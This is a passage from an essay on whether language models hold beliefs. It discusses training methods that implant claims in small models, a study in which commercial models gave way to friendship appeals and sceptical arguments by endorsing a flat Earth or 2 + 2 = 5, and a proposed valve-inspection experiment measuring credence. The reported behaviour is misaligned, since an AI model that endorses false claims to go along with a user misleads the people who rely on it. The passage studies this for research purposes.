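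After training, Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model Sutradhar and Roger tested, acted on about 90 per cent of the claims on simple questions, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger interpret this as mostly following the tag. The model could also believe the claims on the word of a source that it names.

All these models are small compared with the leading commercial systems of 2026, so it is unclear how far the results extend. Sutradhar and Roger think more capable models may resist their method, because such models have stronger prior views and are more likely to detect a conflict with the tag. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on each claim separately worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

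### Pressure that is not evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, would keep very well-supported beliefs when a user gave no evidence against them. The false claims in the test were that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false and 2 + 2 = 5.

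The models at first rejected these claims. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model that learned everything from data cannot be certain of anything. They also used the models' concessions against them and criticised how they argued. The researchers tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. In some conversations, the models endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to the sceptical arguments.

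A user's friendship has no bearing on the shape of the Earth, so a model that endorses a flat Earth for the sake of friendship is not following the evidence. It may just be going along with the user. By contrast, even a bad sceptical argument could be a reason to suspend judgement. When the brain-in-a-vat argument shakes Clarke's philosophy student, nobody concludes that she had only accepted, rather than believed, that she has hands.

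The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. For each model and claim, Sokol and colleagues recorded whether the model gave way in at least one of five conversations. Suppose a model gives way one time in five, and the conversations are independent. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so a model that usually stands firm would still probably count as having given way. The researchers also did not put people through the same conversations, and some people might say that the Earth is flat to end one.

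Sokol and colleagues told the models to do more than entertain the false claims, and they excluded answers that were openly hypothetical. They acknowledge that a model might still go along with the user without saying so. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and then described a sun circling above a vast plain, but a storyteller could give the same description without believing it.

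A more revealing test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, for the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it gave a route far to the south across the Pacific, it would still be relying on a round Earth. A route that made sense only on a flat map would mean the false claim had spread to a practical task. Even then, the model might be acting on a premise it did not believe, so the researcher should also ask for a route when the user has said that a real aircraft will fly it.

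### An experiment on the cost of error

To test a model's stakes sensitivity, a researcher needs to measure its confidence separately from its choices. Hofweber and colleagues offer a way of measuring confidence. The researcher asks, "Is it the case that p?", and reads the probabilities that the model gives to its possible replies. If A is the total probability of replies that agree and D the total for replies that disagree, the model's credence in p is

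A/(A + D)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.72 to "yes", 0.08 to "no" and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Because the researcher reads the probabilities themselves, she could detect changes too small for a person to report. The measure assumes that the model's answers reveal what it believes, so it would not work for a model that lies.

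Suppose she gives a model an inspection record for a valve and tells it that 5 in 1,000 valves with the same record fail. In some conversations the valve will control a garden sprinkler, and in others the oxygen supply to a hospital ward. A further inspection costs 10, and would reveal any fault. If a failure would cost 100 in the garden and 1,000,000 in the hospital, the expected losses without the inspection are

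0.005 × 100 = 0.5 and 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000

so the model should recommend the inspection only for the hospital.

In one set of conversations, the researcher would ask whether the valve is sound and calculate the model's credence. In another set, she would ask whether to fit the valve at once or inspect it first. Because each conversation starts from the same state, the answer to one question cannot influence the answer to the other.

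If only the recommendation changed, the model would be behaving like Bratman with his chair and ladder. If its credence fell as well, she would have to rule out some explanations that apply especially to language models. In the stories and news reports that models learn from, a writer who mentions that a fault could kill patients often goes on to describe one. The word "hospital" could therefore lead the model to assign a higher probability to a failure even though the inspection record was the same. She could control for this by mentioning both uses in every prompt and saying that a coin toss had decided between them.

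Fine-tuning may also have made the model cautious about anything medical. To check, she could ask it whether the valve is made of brass, as the record states. If the model's credence in this fell as much in the hospital conversations as its credence that the valve would work, the change would reflect general caution rather than a particular doubt about the valve working. A truth probe could give a second measure of the model's attitude, if it still sorted other sentences correctly in both settings.

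The model has nothing to lose if the valve fails, so the experiment would show only how it responds to consequences for other people. The model could still show something like acceptance. The researcher could have it plan the hospital's oxygen supply without telling it what to assume. If it arranged a reserve on the premise that the valve would fail, but still put the chance of failure at 5 in 1,000 when a user asked, it would be using a cautious premise much as Bratman's builder does.
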